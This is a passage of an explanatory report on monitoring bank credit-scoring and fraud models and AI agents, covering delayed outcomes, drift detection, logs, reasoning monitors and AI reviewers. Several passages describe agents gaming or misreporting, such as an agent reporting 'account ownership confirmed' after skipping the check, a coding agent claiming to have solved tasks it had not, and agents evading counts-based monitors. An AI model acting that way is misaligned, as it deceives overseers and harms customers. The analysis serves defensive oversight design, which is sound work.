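Reviewers can spot a wrong income figure on the day of the decision, but outcomes analysis can't begin until borrowers have had time to default. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that default usually means three missed payments within a 12-month cycle, so the wait is often a year. Statisticians call these outcomes labels and the wait label delay.

Models can get noticeably worse during the wait. Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, tested two fraud models on a public set of 590,540 online payments. One was a neural network that reads payments as a sequence, and the other combined many small decision trees. Uddin first tested them on randomly chosen payments, then trained them on the earliest 75% of payments and tested them on the latest 25%.

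The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a random fraudulent payment a higher score than a random honest one. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.858, so it ranked such pairs wrongly 14% of the time instead of 8%. The tree model's fell only from 0.902 to 0.900. A bank that chose its model by the random test would have picked the neural network, which did worse on later payments. Some of the neural network's drop may be due to the random test being too easy, because it used payments from the same months as the training data. But the tree model had the same advantage in that test, and its AUC barely fell.

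*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed a fraud model over four successive periods without retraining. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of fraud caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A related measure that covers all alert thresholds fell by 46%. Fraud also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of payments during the test, which lowers both measures, but probably not by that much. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% better on F1 but also got worse over time.

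Uddin proposes retraining the neural network if its monthly AUC stays below 0.85 for two consecutive months. But the bank can calculate a month's AUC only when it knows which payments were fraudulent. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who work at Mastercard, report in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* that finding this out often takes one to six months. Uddin's rule could therefore trigger retraining three to eight months after the problem began. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, which used data on mental health, tested an alarm based on true outcomes. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the model started to fail. With delays typical of the field, it never went off before the simulation ended.

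A lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes such outcomes as having an infinite delay, but keeps the reason an outcome is missing separate, because the reason determines the bias. If the lender's system starts to refuse good borrowers, the repayment record of approved borrowers may even improve. To learn about its refusals, the lender would have to approve a few applicants it would normally decline and see whether they repay.

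For approved loans, the bank can compare early outcomes, such as the shares of January's and June's borrowers who missed their first payment, measured at the same loan age. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) includes this among seven kinds of substitute evidence. The comparison works only while early missed payments keep the same relation to later defaults. If the bank began letting customers postpone their first payment, for example, early missed payments would fall, but later defaults might not.

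### Estimating harm without outcomes

A drift alarm based on inputs or decisions doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate. Some shifts are harmless, such as an increase in applications from people whom the model scores accurately. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy before the outcomes are known.

The simplest method is to rely on the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, the bank expects 40 defaults and can estimate from such figures how often the model's decisions will be wrong. Solozobov points out that this is circular. When the relation between applications and repayment changes, the probabilities become wrong too, and the method usually makes the model look better than it is.

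Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a second model instead. Their team at J.P. Morgan trains it on past cases with known outcomes to predict how wrong the first model will be in a given case. Its predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as it tends to put cases with large errors above cases with small ones. The method then has three more steps:

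1. Using other past cases, the bank picks a cut-off for the predicted error, so that at least 80% of the cases above it really had large errors.
2. The second model scores every new case, and the bank tracks the share above the cut-off.
3. An alarm sounds when that share has risen by more than chance and a chosen tolerance would allow. The method uses a confidence sequence, so the bank can check as often as it likes.

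The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the share of cases that the second model wrongly flags does not rise after the system goes into use. The bank can't check this assumption without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of it in their tests.

The method was tested on thousands of artificial shifts, each made by removing most examples of a group from the training data and later bringing the group back. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. But these shifts suit the method, because the harm comes from a recognisable group that the first model handles badly.

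A test on real differences was harder. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000, each using 2014 census data from one American state, and then applied them to other states and to later years, up to 2018. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for averaging the predicted errors, and 2% of its alarms were false. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter. Still, a bank that relied on this method alone should expect to miss many real declines in accuracy.

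Sethi and colleagues also use a second model to predict from immediately available signals whether a fraud model has deteriorated. Solozobov notes that a bank that wants to copy this method can't repeat the test, because the data belong to Mastercard, and that the method gives one estimate a month, which is slow for a system that makes decisions every second.

Solozobov's own test combined signals from the model's scores, its inputs and its confidence. It used the same public payments data as Uddin and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every artificial shift that changed the inputs but none that changed only their relation to fraud, because a change of that kind can't be detected without outcomes. Solozobov therefore wants banks to keep checking their estimates against true outcomes as these arrive. If the signals disagree in the meantime, the bank should send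 a sample of recent decisions to reviewers or try to get the outcomes of some cases sooner.

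## What changes when the decisions are made by AI agents?

A credit-scoring model runs the same calculation on every application, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes. It might look up a customer's payments, search a policy manual, query another agent and then close the case. The steps behind its approvals can change while its approval rate stays the same, so a bank has to monitor the steps as well as the results.

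### What banks use agents for

Most agents in finance still assist staff and have little power to act alone. The best evidence is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. But 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving results for customers.

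Accounts from individual banks are consistent with this. At BNY, an American bank that serves investment funds, an agent can read a client's email about an unsettled transfer, gather the records and draft a reply, which a manager reviews before it goes out (PYMNTS, *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews*, 2026). FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026). In Singapore, DBS provides about 1,500 employees with agents that draft credit assessments of companies.

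Other surveys found far fewer deployments. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* describes a survey, paid for by an AI vendor, in which 18% of banking leaders said their bank was actively deploying agents. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that about 21% of financial firms worldwide had got past the pilot stage. The surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap probably comes from respondents counting different things as agents. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) notes that there is no clear definition and recommends scepticism about claims of adoption. What a bank lets its agents do is therefore more informative than whether it has any.

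### Why an agent's validation goes out of date

Validation assumes that a model stays the same until the bank changes it. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) argues that agents break this assumption in several ways. This may be one reason the American guidance of April 2026 leaves agents out.

First, an agent's steps vary between runs. Its language model usually picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same fraud alert may lead the agent to check payroll records on one run and skip them on the next. Validators see only the sequences of steps that the agent takes during their tests. Narayanan and Nagaraj would require at least 500 test runs for the riskiest agents. A sequence that occurs on average once in 500 runs would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 500 test runs, but an agent that handled 2,000 alerts a day would follow it about four times a day.

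The agent's purpose can also shift when somebody edits its instructions. Suppose a manager with a backlog adds the line "close alerts on established customers quickly". The model and the bank's list of models stay the same, but the agent now does a different job. Narayanan and Nagaraj want banks to treat every such edit as a change of model. The bank would store a digital fingerprint of the approved instructions, compare it with the fingerprint of those in use at every run, and suspend the agent if they differ. This would catch the manager's edit but not a change to the policy manual that the agent consults.

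The third problem is that a vendor can update the underlying model without the bank doing anything. According to DIGIT, third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms consider highly material. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms say they understand these outside systems in depth, while 81% rely mainly on the vendor's assurances. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical hedge fund whose vendor upgrades a model the fund uses to read news. The fund's pattern of returns changes, but no alert goes off because no single part of the system has broken.

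Narayanan and Nagaraj propose suspending an agent as soon as its underlying model changes and validating it again before the bank resumes using it. They would allow no exceptions for agents in the two riskiest tiers. This is expensive for a bank whose vendor releases updates often, and it works only if the bank knows about each update. They would have the bank's software repeatedly check which version the vendor's system is running, but this would miss any change the vendor makes without changing the version number.

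A bank can look for unannounced changes by replaying old cases. Each night it could give 300 past alerts to a copy of the agent that has no power to act, and compare the steps with those of earlier nights. If an update made the agent skip a required check in 2% of cases, at least one replay would have a 99.8% chance of showing it. Because an agent's steps vary even without an update, the bank would first need a few weeks of replays to learn how much variation is normal. The replays also can't show how the updated model handles kinds of fraud missing from the old alerts.

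### What a bank can monitor instead

With a credit score, the bank has one number per applicant to track, but it can calculate several measures from an agent's record of actions. In the table, an escalation is a case the agent passes to a person. An override is a decision a person rejects before it takes effect, and a reversal is one the bank undoes afterward.

| Measure | Fault it might reveal | Harmless explanation |
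|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent calls, and in what order | It skips a check, or makes the check after deciding | The mix of cases has changed |
| Share of actions just under a limit on its authority | It splits large payments to stay under the limit | Typical payments have grown |
| Attempts that the software blocks | It tries to do things outside its job | The bank set the limit too tightly |
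| Escalation rate | It keeps cases that it should pass on | Cases have become simpler |
| Override and reversal rates | Its decisions have got worse | New staff are stricter |
| Disagreement between similar cases | The result depends on chance | More cases are borderline |

The bank can treat each common order in which the agent uses its tools as a category and compare its current share of cases with its share in a reference period, as it does for approvals and declines. It can also run each case twice and measure how often the results differ. Suppose that 90% of alerts always get the same result, while the agent clears the other 10% on half of its runs. Two runs will then give different results on 5% of alerts. If that figure rises to 8% and the agent still clears the uncertain alerts half the time, those alerts now make up 16% of the total.

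Override rates are the hardest to interpret. If staff reject fewer of an agent's proposals, the agent may have improved or the staff may have stopped reading, as with the code reviewers whose approvals rose during 2025. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes also recording how long people take to approve, how often they edit a proposal, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. If the log shows that people approve by reflex, the paper would classify the agent by how much it actually does on its own, even if the software requires a human approval for every step.

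These measures depend on a good log. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose recording the agent's stated reasoning, every tool it called, what each tool returned and the action it took, in a file that nobody can alter. The risk function should be able to read this file without going through the business that owns the agent, which helps protect the risk function's independence. The entries about tools should come from the tools, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. In coding-agent tests described by Jarmak, one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check showed that it had solved the task in only 44%.

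Assembling such a log is difficult, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the problem in NIST AI 800-4, its report on the challenges of monitoring deployed AI. Hsu and colleagues cite the report on the challenges of detecting drift, logging across separate systems and monitoring a system while it runs. For example, a single fraud alert might leave one record with the model's vendor, another in the bank's case files and a third with an identity-checking company. To find out whether the agent checked an identity before or after it cleared the alert, the bank has to match all three records, and the systems' clocks may disagree.

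Only about half of the firms in the British survey reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles. *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by the British technology trade body techUK, lists human oversight at scale and drift in agents' behaviour among the problems that financial firms are still working on.

### An agent that skips a check

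Suppose the invented lender also has an agent that works through 2,000 fraud alerts a day on loan applications. It normally clears 1,600 and escalates 400. Before it clears an alert, it must check with an outside service whether the bank account that will receive the loan belongs to the applicant. On a typical day, this check catches 60 fraudulent applications that otherwise look harmless.

One night the vendor updates the underlying model, and the agent starts skipping the check on 30% of alerts. It now clears 18 of those 60 frauds, so its clearance rate rises from 80% to 80.9% and its escalation rate falls by the same amount. Chance alone can move the daily clearance rate by about 1.8 percentage points either way, so nobody watching it will notice the change. The lender may not discover the frauds until the borrowers miss their payments, and after 90 days it would have made about 1,600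 fraudulent loans.

In the tool log, the share of alerts with an account check falls from 100% to 70%. If alerts arrive evenly through the day, the first missing check would appear after three or four alerts on average, or within about three minutes. The lender can detect the change so much faster in the log because the agent is supposed to run the check every time. If the agent were allowed to skip it for existing customers, for example, the lender would have to compare the share of alerts checked within each type of customer.

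The lender should count alerts that the agent cleared after the service reported a mismatch, as well as calls to the service, because the agent could call it and ignore the reply. Better still, the lender could program its case system to refuse any clearance without a matching reply. A rule that software can enforce doesn't need an alarm, so monitoring is more useful for steps that require judgment, such as how many months of payments to read before deciding that a customer's behaviour is normal.

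### Monitoring an agent's reasoning

A tool log can't show a change in how the agent weighs what it finds. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which a fraudster could learn to exploit. They propose monitoring the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

Software first converts the text of each run into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Validators average the vectors from at least 500 test runs, after people have read at least a tenth of them and judged the reasoning acceptable. In use, the bank averages the latest 100 runs and calculates

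drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

The result is 0 if the averages point the same way, and it grows as they diverge. The bank sets its threshold by repeatedly drawing two random groups, one of 500 and one of 100, from the test runs and measuring how far apart their averages are by chance. For the riskiest agents, the bank allows 5% of these random pairs to exceed the threshold. If an agent's drift exceeds the threshold, a sample of its recent reasoning goes to a person. If the drift exceeds one and a half times the threshold, the agent is suspended, along with every other agent that relies on its output.

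The sizes of the random groups used to set the threshold matter. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold by splitting the 500 test runs into halves, it flagged about 90% of the high-risk agents that had not changed. The threshold was too tight because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250.

In its only test, the corrected method flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that had not. But Narayanan and Nagaraj generated the vectors artificially, without running a language model, and added enough drift to put every affected agent at more than three times its threshold. A change that affected only a few runs would move the average much less. They also acknowledge that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The lender's agent might keep writing "account ownership confirmed" after it had stopped checking, and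 this monitor would probably not detect the change.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor that tracks how a system's decisions relate to their costs, without using the text. A bank can use the decisions and costs to calculate an upper limit on how much the system loses by deciding before the costs are known, then compare that limit with the one at validation. They tested this only on synthetic data too. For fraud, the bank would also have to wait until it knew the losses before it could calculate the limit.

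### Reliability profiles

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for each agent rather than a new alarm. The document would state what the agent may do and which changes would make that statement void. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and their September 2026 draft is partly a response to the lack of American guidance on agents.

The claim in an Agent Reliability Profile has four parts: how much the agent does on its own, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. One example is an agent that investigates money-laundering alerts. It may read case files, draft its findings and recommend a result, but an analyst has to approve before anyone closes the case. If during testing the agent tries to close a case itself or invents a fact in a draft, the bank cannot issue the profile. The profile expires after a month, or sooner if the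 model, tools, types of crime covered or controls change materially.

The lender's fraud agent clears alerts without approval, so its profile would put it in a higher tier of autonomy. The main risk in that tier is the handoff, when the agent escalates a case and a person has to take over. Testers would measure how reliably the agent escalates cases, how long the person takes to respond, and what happens to the case in the meantime.

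A bank can compile a first-level profile from its own documents and settings without testing anything. At the second level the bank tests the agent, and at the third an independent assessor runs the tests. The profile gets the level of its weakest part, so thorough tests of an agent's controls can't make up for untested claims about human approval.

The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it works. Hsu and colleagues say that one next step is to compile profiles for real agents. They don't know whether different reviewers would classify the same agent alike, or whether tests with seeded errors predict how staff handle unusual cases in real work. A profile becomes void when the model changes, but this protects a bank only if somebody notices the change. The profile also doesn't cover fairness, so an agent could satisfy it and still treat two groups of applicants differently.

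### Can a second AI do the challenging?

Banks have an obvious reason to use another AI to read thousands of long logs every day. Hsu and colleagues include checks by an independent second model in their catalogue of controls. If a person needed ten minutes to review each of the fraud agent's 1,600 daily clearances, the lender would need about 38 people to do 267 hours of work a day. If an AI review cost ten cents, the lender could check them all for $160. An AI reviewer also doesn't get tired during a shift, and the bank can rerun it on last month's cases whenever the instructions change.

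Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing. Expertise is the easiest to test, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. In Litvak's test of this kind, AI reviewers differed widely in how many they caught. But spotting a wrong clearance takes only the expertise of a good underwriter. An AI that approves or rejects clearances one at a time is still doing case-by-case review, though faster. To challenge the agent, it would also have to look across the logs for errors with a common cause and question whether the procedure itself makes sense.

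Independence is a bigger problem, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the reviewing model from another vendor may help less than a bank expects.

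Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency with a different measure. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they have no mistakes in common. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

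Both studies used models more than a year old, and neither tested fraud alerts. The 60% figure also doesn't apply directly to fraud alerts, because an alert has only two possible results, so two models that are both wrong always agree. A bank needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong when the agent is wrong. Suppose 40 of the lender's 1,600 daily clearances are mistakes, and the reviewer misses 10% of errors in general. Four mistakes a day will get past the reviewer if its errors are unrelated to the agent's, but 20 will if it misses half of the errors the agent makes.

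Litvak's results suggest that several different reviewers are better than one, but only up to a point, because every system missed the same few omissions. That is worrying for the lender, since a skipped account check is also an omission.

The lender can reduce this overlap by giving the reviewer different evidence. If the agent's summary says "account ownership confirmed" but no check was ever requested, a reviewer that reads only the summary has no reason to object. It would need the account service's own log to find the error. The reviewer should also reach its own decision before it sees the agent's, for the same reason that a human underwriter should. The risk function, not the lending business, should choose the reviewer's model and write its instructions. Otherwise a manager who wants fewer delays could tell the reviewer to object less.

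An AI reviewer has only as much standing as the bank gives it. Jarmak distinguishes advisory reviews, in which an action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from gates, in which a rejection stops the action. The bank can easily build a gate for single clearances. But a person with the authority to withdraw the agent from use or make its owner fix it must still act on the AI reviewer's findings. The specialists at JPMorgan Chase who correctly estimated the London portfolio's possible losses had the same difficulty, and an AI's report is probably even easier to ignore.

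### Validating the reviewer

The reviewer is another system that the bank relies on, so somebody has to validate it too. The usual first step is to compare its verdicts with an expert's, but the percentage of agreement can be misleading. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items and both fail five. Each also fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90% of the items, but since each grader passes 90% of them, they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance, is only 0.44. If one grader is the expert and the other is the AI, the AI has missed half of the ten items that the expert failed. If both graders pass everything, they agree 100% of the time and kappa can't be calculated.

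The catch rate on seeded errors is more useful, provided the seeds resemble the agent's own mistakes. Staff may invent errors that the agent never makes and that any language model can spot. The lender should instead give the reviewer copies of real clearances that later turned out to be fraudulent, with the outcome removed. It should also include sound clearances, because a reviewer that objects to everything catches every error but is useless. The lender has to repeat the test whenever either model changes, because the mistakes the two share may have changed too.

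Past fraud cases can't reveal an error that nobody has ever detected, so people still need to read a random sample of the alerts that both the agent and the reviewer cleared. If 20 mistakes a day get past both, a daily sample of 100 alerts has about a 72% chance of containing at least one. At ten minutes per alert, reading the sample takes about 17 hours, or a day's work for two or three people.

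## Which harms does monitoring of patterns miss?

Monitoring of patterns compares totals with earlier totals, so it misses faults that leave the totals unchanged. Some of these faults are large.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose the invented lender's software starts attaching some credit scores to the wrong applicants. Each hour the system declines 200 people it should have approved and approves 200 it should have declined, which adds up to 9,600 wrong decisions a day. It still approves 3,000 applicants, refers 750 and declines 1,250 an hour, so the PSI is zero. The distribution of scores hasn't changed either, because the same scores are attached to different people.

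A lender can also buy inaccurate scores from another company. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the American credit bureau Equifax sold inaccurate credit scores after "test code" got into a live scoring server. The consumer group NCLC (2025) dates the faulty code to March 2022 and says it affected hundreds of thousands of people. If about as many scores were too high as too low, a lender that bought them might have seen no change in its approval rate.

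In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own name, prove that this problem arises more generally. If a fault changes nothing that the monitors measure, adding monitors of the same kind, checking more often or measuring more precisely won't detect it. Their example is a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations, such as deletions. If the agent makes as many deletions as before, but in the main copy of the code instead of a scratch copy, every count stays normal. Only a monitor that records what the agent deleted would reveal the change.

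The lender therefore needs to compare individual decisions as well as shares. When staff run last month's applications through today's system, they should count how many applicants get a different result. That count would expose a change in the scoring code, but not live scores being matched to the wrong people, because the stored applications already have the right scores. A random sample of files would expose those mix-ups. If 8% of decisions were wrong, 300 reviews would include about 24 errors, and a reviewer who compared the score with the applicant's credit report should see the mismatch.

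Solozobov also proposes running a second model on the same cases and tracking how often the two disagree, but does not test this. The comparison wouldn't help if both models received the same wrong scores.

### Slow change and a moving reference

Monitoring misses slow changes when its reference period keeps moving forward, as in the earlier example of weekly comparisons. PSI makes this worse because it grows roughly with the square of the size of a shift. If a shift happens in 20 equal steps, the PSI for each step is only about 1/400 of the PSI for the whole shift.

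Suppose the lender's approval rate falls by one percentage point a month, from 60% to 40%, while declines rise from 25% to 45%. PSI measured against the original reference passes 0.10 in the fifteenth month and reaches 0.20 in the twentieth, but PSI measured against the previous month never exceeds 0.0006.

*CredWise* (2026), a paper on a credit-risk system, compares loans from 2017 and 2018 separately with a fixed reference period, 2007 to 2016. For one input, the share of their card and other revolving credit limits that borrowers were using, the PSI was 0.097 in 2017, just under the usual threshold for an investigation, and 0.331 in 2018, well above the threshold for rebuilding a model. If the shift went steadily in one direction, comparing 2018 with 2017 alone would have given only about 0.07.

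A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. After enough years almost everything differs from it, so the alarm is always on and staff stop paying attention. The lender should keep both kinds and require approval for every update of the fixed one. Before each approval, somebody outside the lending business would have to explain how far the shares have moved since the last update, and why.

### Faults in small groups

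A fault confined to 0.2% of applicants affects 240 people a day at the lender. Even if the system declines all of them, the overall approval rate falls by only 0.12 percentage points, less than the 0.3 points it can move by chance. The group's own approval rate would fall from 60% to zero, which would be obvious within a few hours to anyone monitoring that group. But nobody knows in advance which group to monitor, and it takes 500 groups of this size to cover all the applicants.

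If the lender tests 500 groups daily and accepts the usual 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, it will get about 25 false alarms a day. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms to about one day in twenty, but each group's approval rate has to change more before it triggers an alarm.

| Equal groups | Applications per group per day | False alarms a day without correction | Change that raises an alarm | Change needed after correction |
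|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120,000 | 0.05 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 2,400 | 2.5 | 2 points | 3.3 points |
| 500 | 240 | 25 | 6.2 points | 12.3 points |

With 500 groups and the correction, monitoring would miss a fall from 60% to 50% in one group on about three days in four. Adding up the evidence over several days, as a CUSUM chart does, would help if the fault lasts.

PSI is particularly unsuitable here because it raises false alarms in small samples. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that had not changed. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni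 correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed results list the same number with and without it, so the experiment is poor evidence on that point.

Some groups are too small for any statistical test. GlobeSt (2022) reports that from June 2013 to September 2018 the American bank Wells Fargo failed to offer easier mortgage terms to about 190 households, or about three a month, because its records wrongly listed the borrowers as dead. The households later received about $2.4 million in total, according to The WBK Firm's *CFPB Closes 2022 with $3.7 Billion Consent Order Against National Bank*.

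A rule that flags contradictions is more useful here. If the bank has listed a borrower as dead and that borrower phones the call centre, the one call is enough reason to check the record. But such rules catch only the contradictions that somebody thought of beforehand.

### Applicants whose outcomes never arrive

Declined applicants never get the chance to repay, so a lender's mistaken refusals don't appear in its figures, and excessive caution can look like good performance. Suppose a lender approves 3,000 loans an hour, of which 120 (4%) end in default. Managers then raise the cut-off score, and the system declines another 200 applicants an hour, 20 of whom would have defaulted. The lender now has 100 defaults among 2,800 loans, so its default rate falls to 3.6%. The outcomes analysis shows an improvement, although the lender is turning away another 180 applicants an hour who would have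 repaid.

Retraining the model may not correct a mistake. If the system declines everyone who has lived at their address for less than a year, the lender has no repayment records for them, so the next model can't learn that many of them are good borrowers.

The best remedy is to approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system would decline. The lender should leave out those who clearly can't afford the loan, because lending to them would do harm. If it approved 30 of the 30,000 people it declines each day, it would have 900 such loans after a month. If 25% of those borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. At a loss of $2,000 per default, that month's loans would cost $450,000, less the interest from borrowers who repaid. The results would take about a year.

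Sampling only applicants just below the cut-off is cheaper but, like the below-threshold tests for money laundering, it gives no information about cases far below it. The lender could instead buy credit records to see how declined applicants repaid loans they got elsewhere. This costs even less, but applicants whom another lender approved are probably better risks than other declined applicants.

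### Faults present from the start

If a system is already faulty when the bank records the reference period, a drift monitor compares faulty decisions with earlier faulty decisions and finds no change. The penalty on thin credit files described earlier could continue for years without causing drift.

Wells Fargo used software to decide whether struggling homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms. From March 2010 to April 2018, the software overstated attorneys' fees, Fortune (2018) reports. As a result, the bank wrongly refused 870 customers, about nine a month, and foreclosed on about 545 of them. Any reference period from those eight years would have included the error.

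Wells Fargo found the calculation error in 2013. According to NAFCU, a trade group for credit unions, the bank "concluded that it did not adversely affect" borrowers' chances of getting new terms, and reversed that conclusion only in March 2018. GlobeSt reports that the bank had tried to correct the error and found that month that it remained. If the bank had recalculated its past refusals with the right fees in 2013, it would have learned then how many customers the error had harmed.

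To find such faults, a bank has to compare the system with something other than its own past behavior. Validators could invent 50 applications, work out the correct results by hand from the bank's written policy, and run the applications through a copy of the live system every night. A case with realistic attorneys' fees would have exposed the Wells Fargo error, as long as the person working out the answer didn't use the bank's formula. These cases test only whether the system follows the policy. If the policy is at fault, as with the thin-file penalty, the system will pass them all, and the bank needs outcomes analysis and comparisons between groups instead.

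### When detection comes too late

Even immediate detection of a fault may come too late if the harm is already permanent. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when nobody can intercept or undo an action, detecting it is no substitute for making the agent unable to take it.

In their model, a bank has three ways to control an agent. It can review actions, make them reversible, or prevent them. The measure of risk is expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1% of customer sessions, and the bank will accept $2,500. A catastrophic action, such as a large payment that the bank can't recall, costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. The worst 1% of sessions can therefore include all of these, and they make up 59% of it. The expected shortfall is at least

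$50,000 × 0.0059 / 0.01 = $29,500

In the simulation it is about $148,000, because many of the losses are well above $50,000. Review and reversal can eliminate every other kind of loss without lowering this figure. The cheapest design that meets the bank's limit makes 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real bank. The result also follows almost immediately from the assumption that review can't stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this assumption has to be defended for each system, and that the bound falls in proportion to the share of catastrophic actions that review blocks. With their simulated figure of $148,000, review would have to block about 98% of those actions to bring the expected shortfall below $2,500.

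Another of their simulations may be more relevant to a high-volume bank because review is effective in it. Reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can't examine everything. At best, 0.066% of sessions still end in a catastrophe, which would be 660 a year for a million sessions.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove a version in which irreversible actions take no time and happen at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one over a period is then

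1 − e^(−rate × time)

If harmful events average one every ten years, and nothing the bank does while the agent is running can change that rate, the chance of one in any year is about 9.5%, whatever monitoring the bank uses. In practice, a bank can switch off an agent that behaves oddly, which stops it from doing further harm. Software faults tend to repeat, so monitoring that is too late to stop the first bad payment may still prevent the next hundred.

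### How many bank decisions fit the assumption?

Nagaraj and Lee list external payments, executed trades and exported data as irreversible, but don't estimate what share of a bank's decisions are irreversible. A rough classification suggests that few lending decisions are.

| Action | Time to intercept it | Can the bank undo it? | Fits the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a loan | None | Usually, though the applicant may have lost a purchase | Rarely |
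| Approving a loan | Until the money goes out | Yes, until then | Only if the payout is immediate |
| Freezing an account | None | Yes, but not the bills missed meanwhile | Mostly not |
| Foreclosing on a home | Months | Seldom, once the home is sold | No |
| Sending an instant payment | Seconds at most | Only if the recipient's side cooperates | Usually |
| Sending customer data to an outsider | None | No | Yes |

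Of the lender's 5,000 hourly decisions, the 1,250 declines and 750 referrals mostly don't fit this description. The 3,000 approvals fit it only if the lender chooses to pay out at once. If it held each payout for an hour, an alarm that took 15 minutes would leave 45 minutes to stop the payment. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Their conclusion therefore leaves more room for monitoring than it first seems to, since a bank can combine a delay with a monitor. Where a delay is impractical, the bank needs a hard limit, such as the caps that trading firms put on orders before the orders reach the market.

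Reversible decisions can still do serious harm. Wells Fargo froze more than a million accounts because of a faulty automated filter for fraudulent deposits, according to Compliance Chief 360's *‘Widespread Mismanagement’ Caused Wells Fargo’s $3.7B CFPB Action*. Unfreezing an account wouldn't undo a late fee or an eviction notice that the customer had received in the meantime.

The foreclosures also show that having time to stop an action helps only if the bank knows something is wrong. Each foreclosure probably took months, but the error lasted eight years. When monitoring misses a fault, a slow action can do as much permanent harm as an instant one.

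### Many agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee's second result is that running many agents reduces a bank's risk per agent less when the agents share an underlying model. Losses average out if the agents fail independently, but adding more agents doesn't average out losses caused by faults in a model they all use. In one simulation, again with illustrative numbers, a single agent needs protection against a bad-case loss of $2,245. The figure falls to $153 per agent with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 per agent when all 256 use the same model.

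Suppose that on any day there is a 0.5% chance of a faulty model update that costs $10,000 per agent, and that each agent's unrelated faults cost an average of $50 a day. With thousands of agents, the unrelated faults cost very close to $50 per agent every day. Days with a faulty update make up half of the worst 1% of days, so the average loss across that worst 1% is $5,050 per agent, whether there are 1,000 agents or 10,000.

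A shared fault also makes it less useful to compare agents with one another. A bank can often spot a single faulty agent this way, but if all the agents change on the same night, none of them stands out. The bank's totals will move further than if one agent had failed, so comparing them with a fixed reference should detect the change sooner, unless the errors cancel out.

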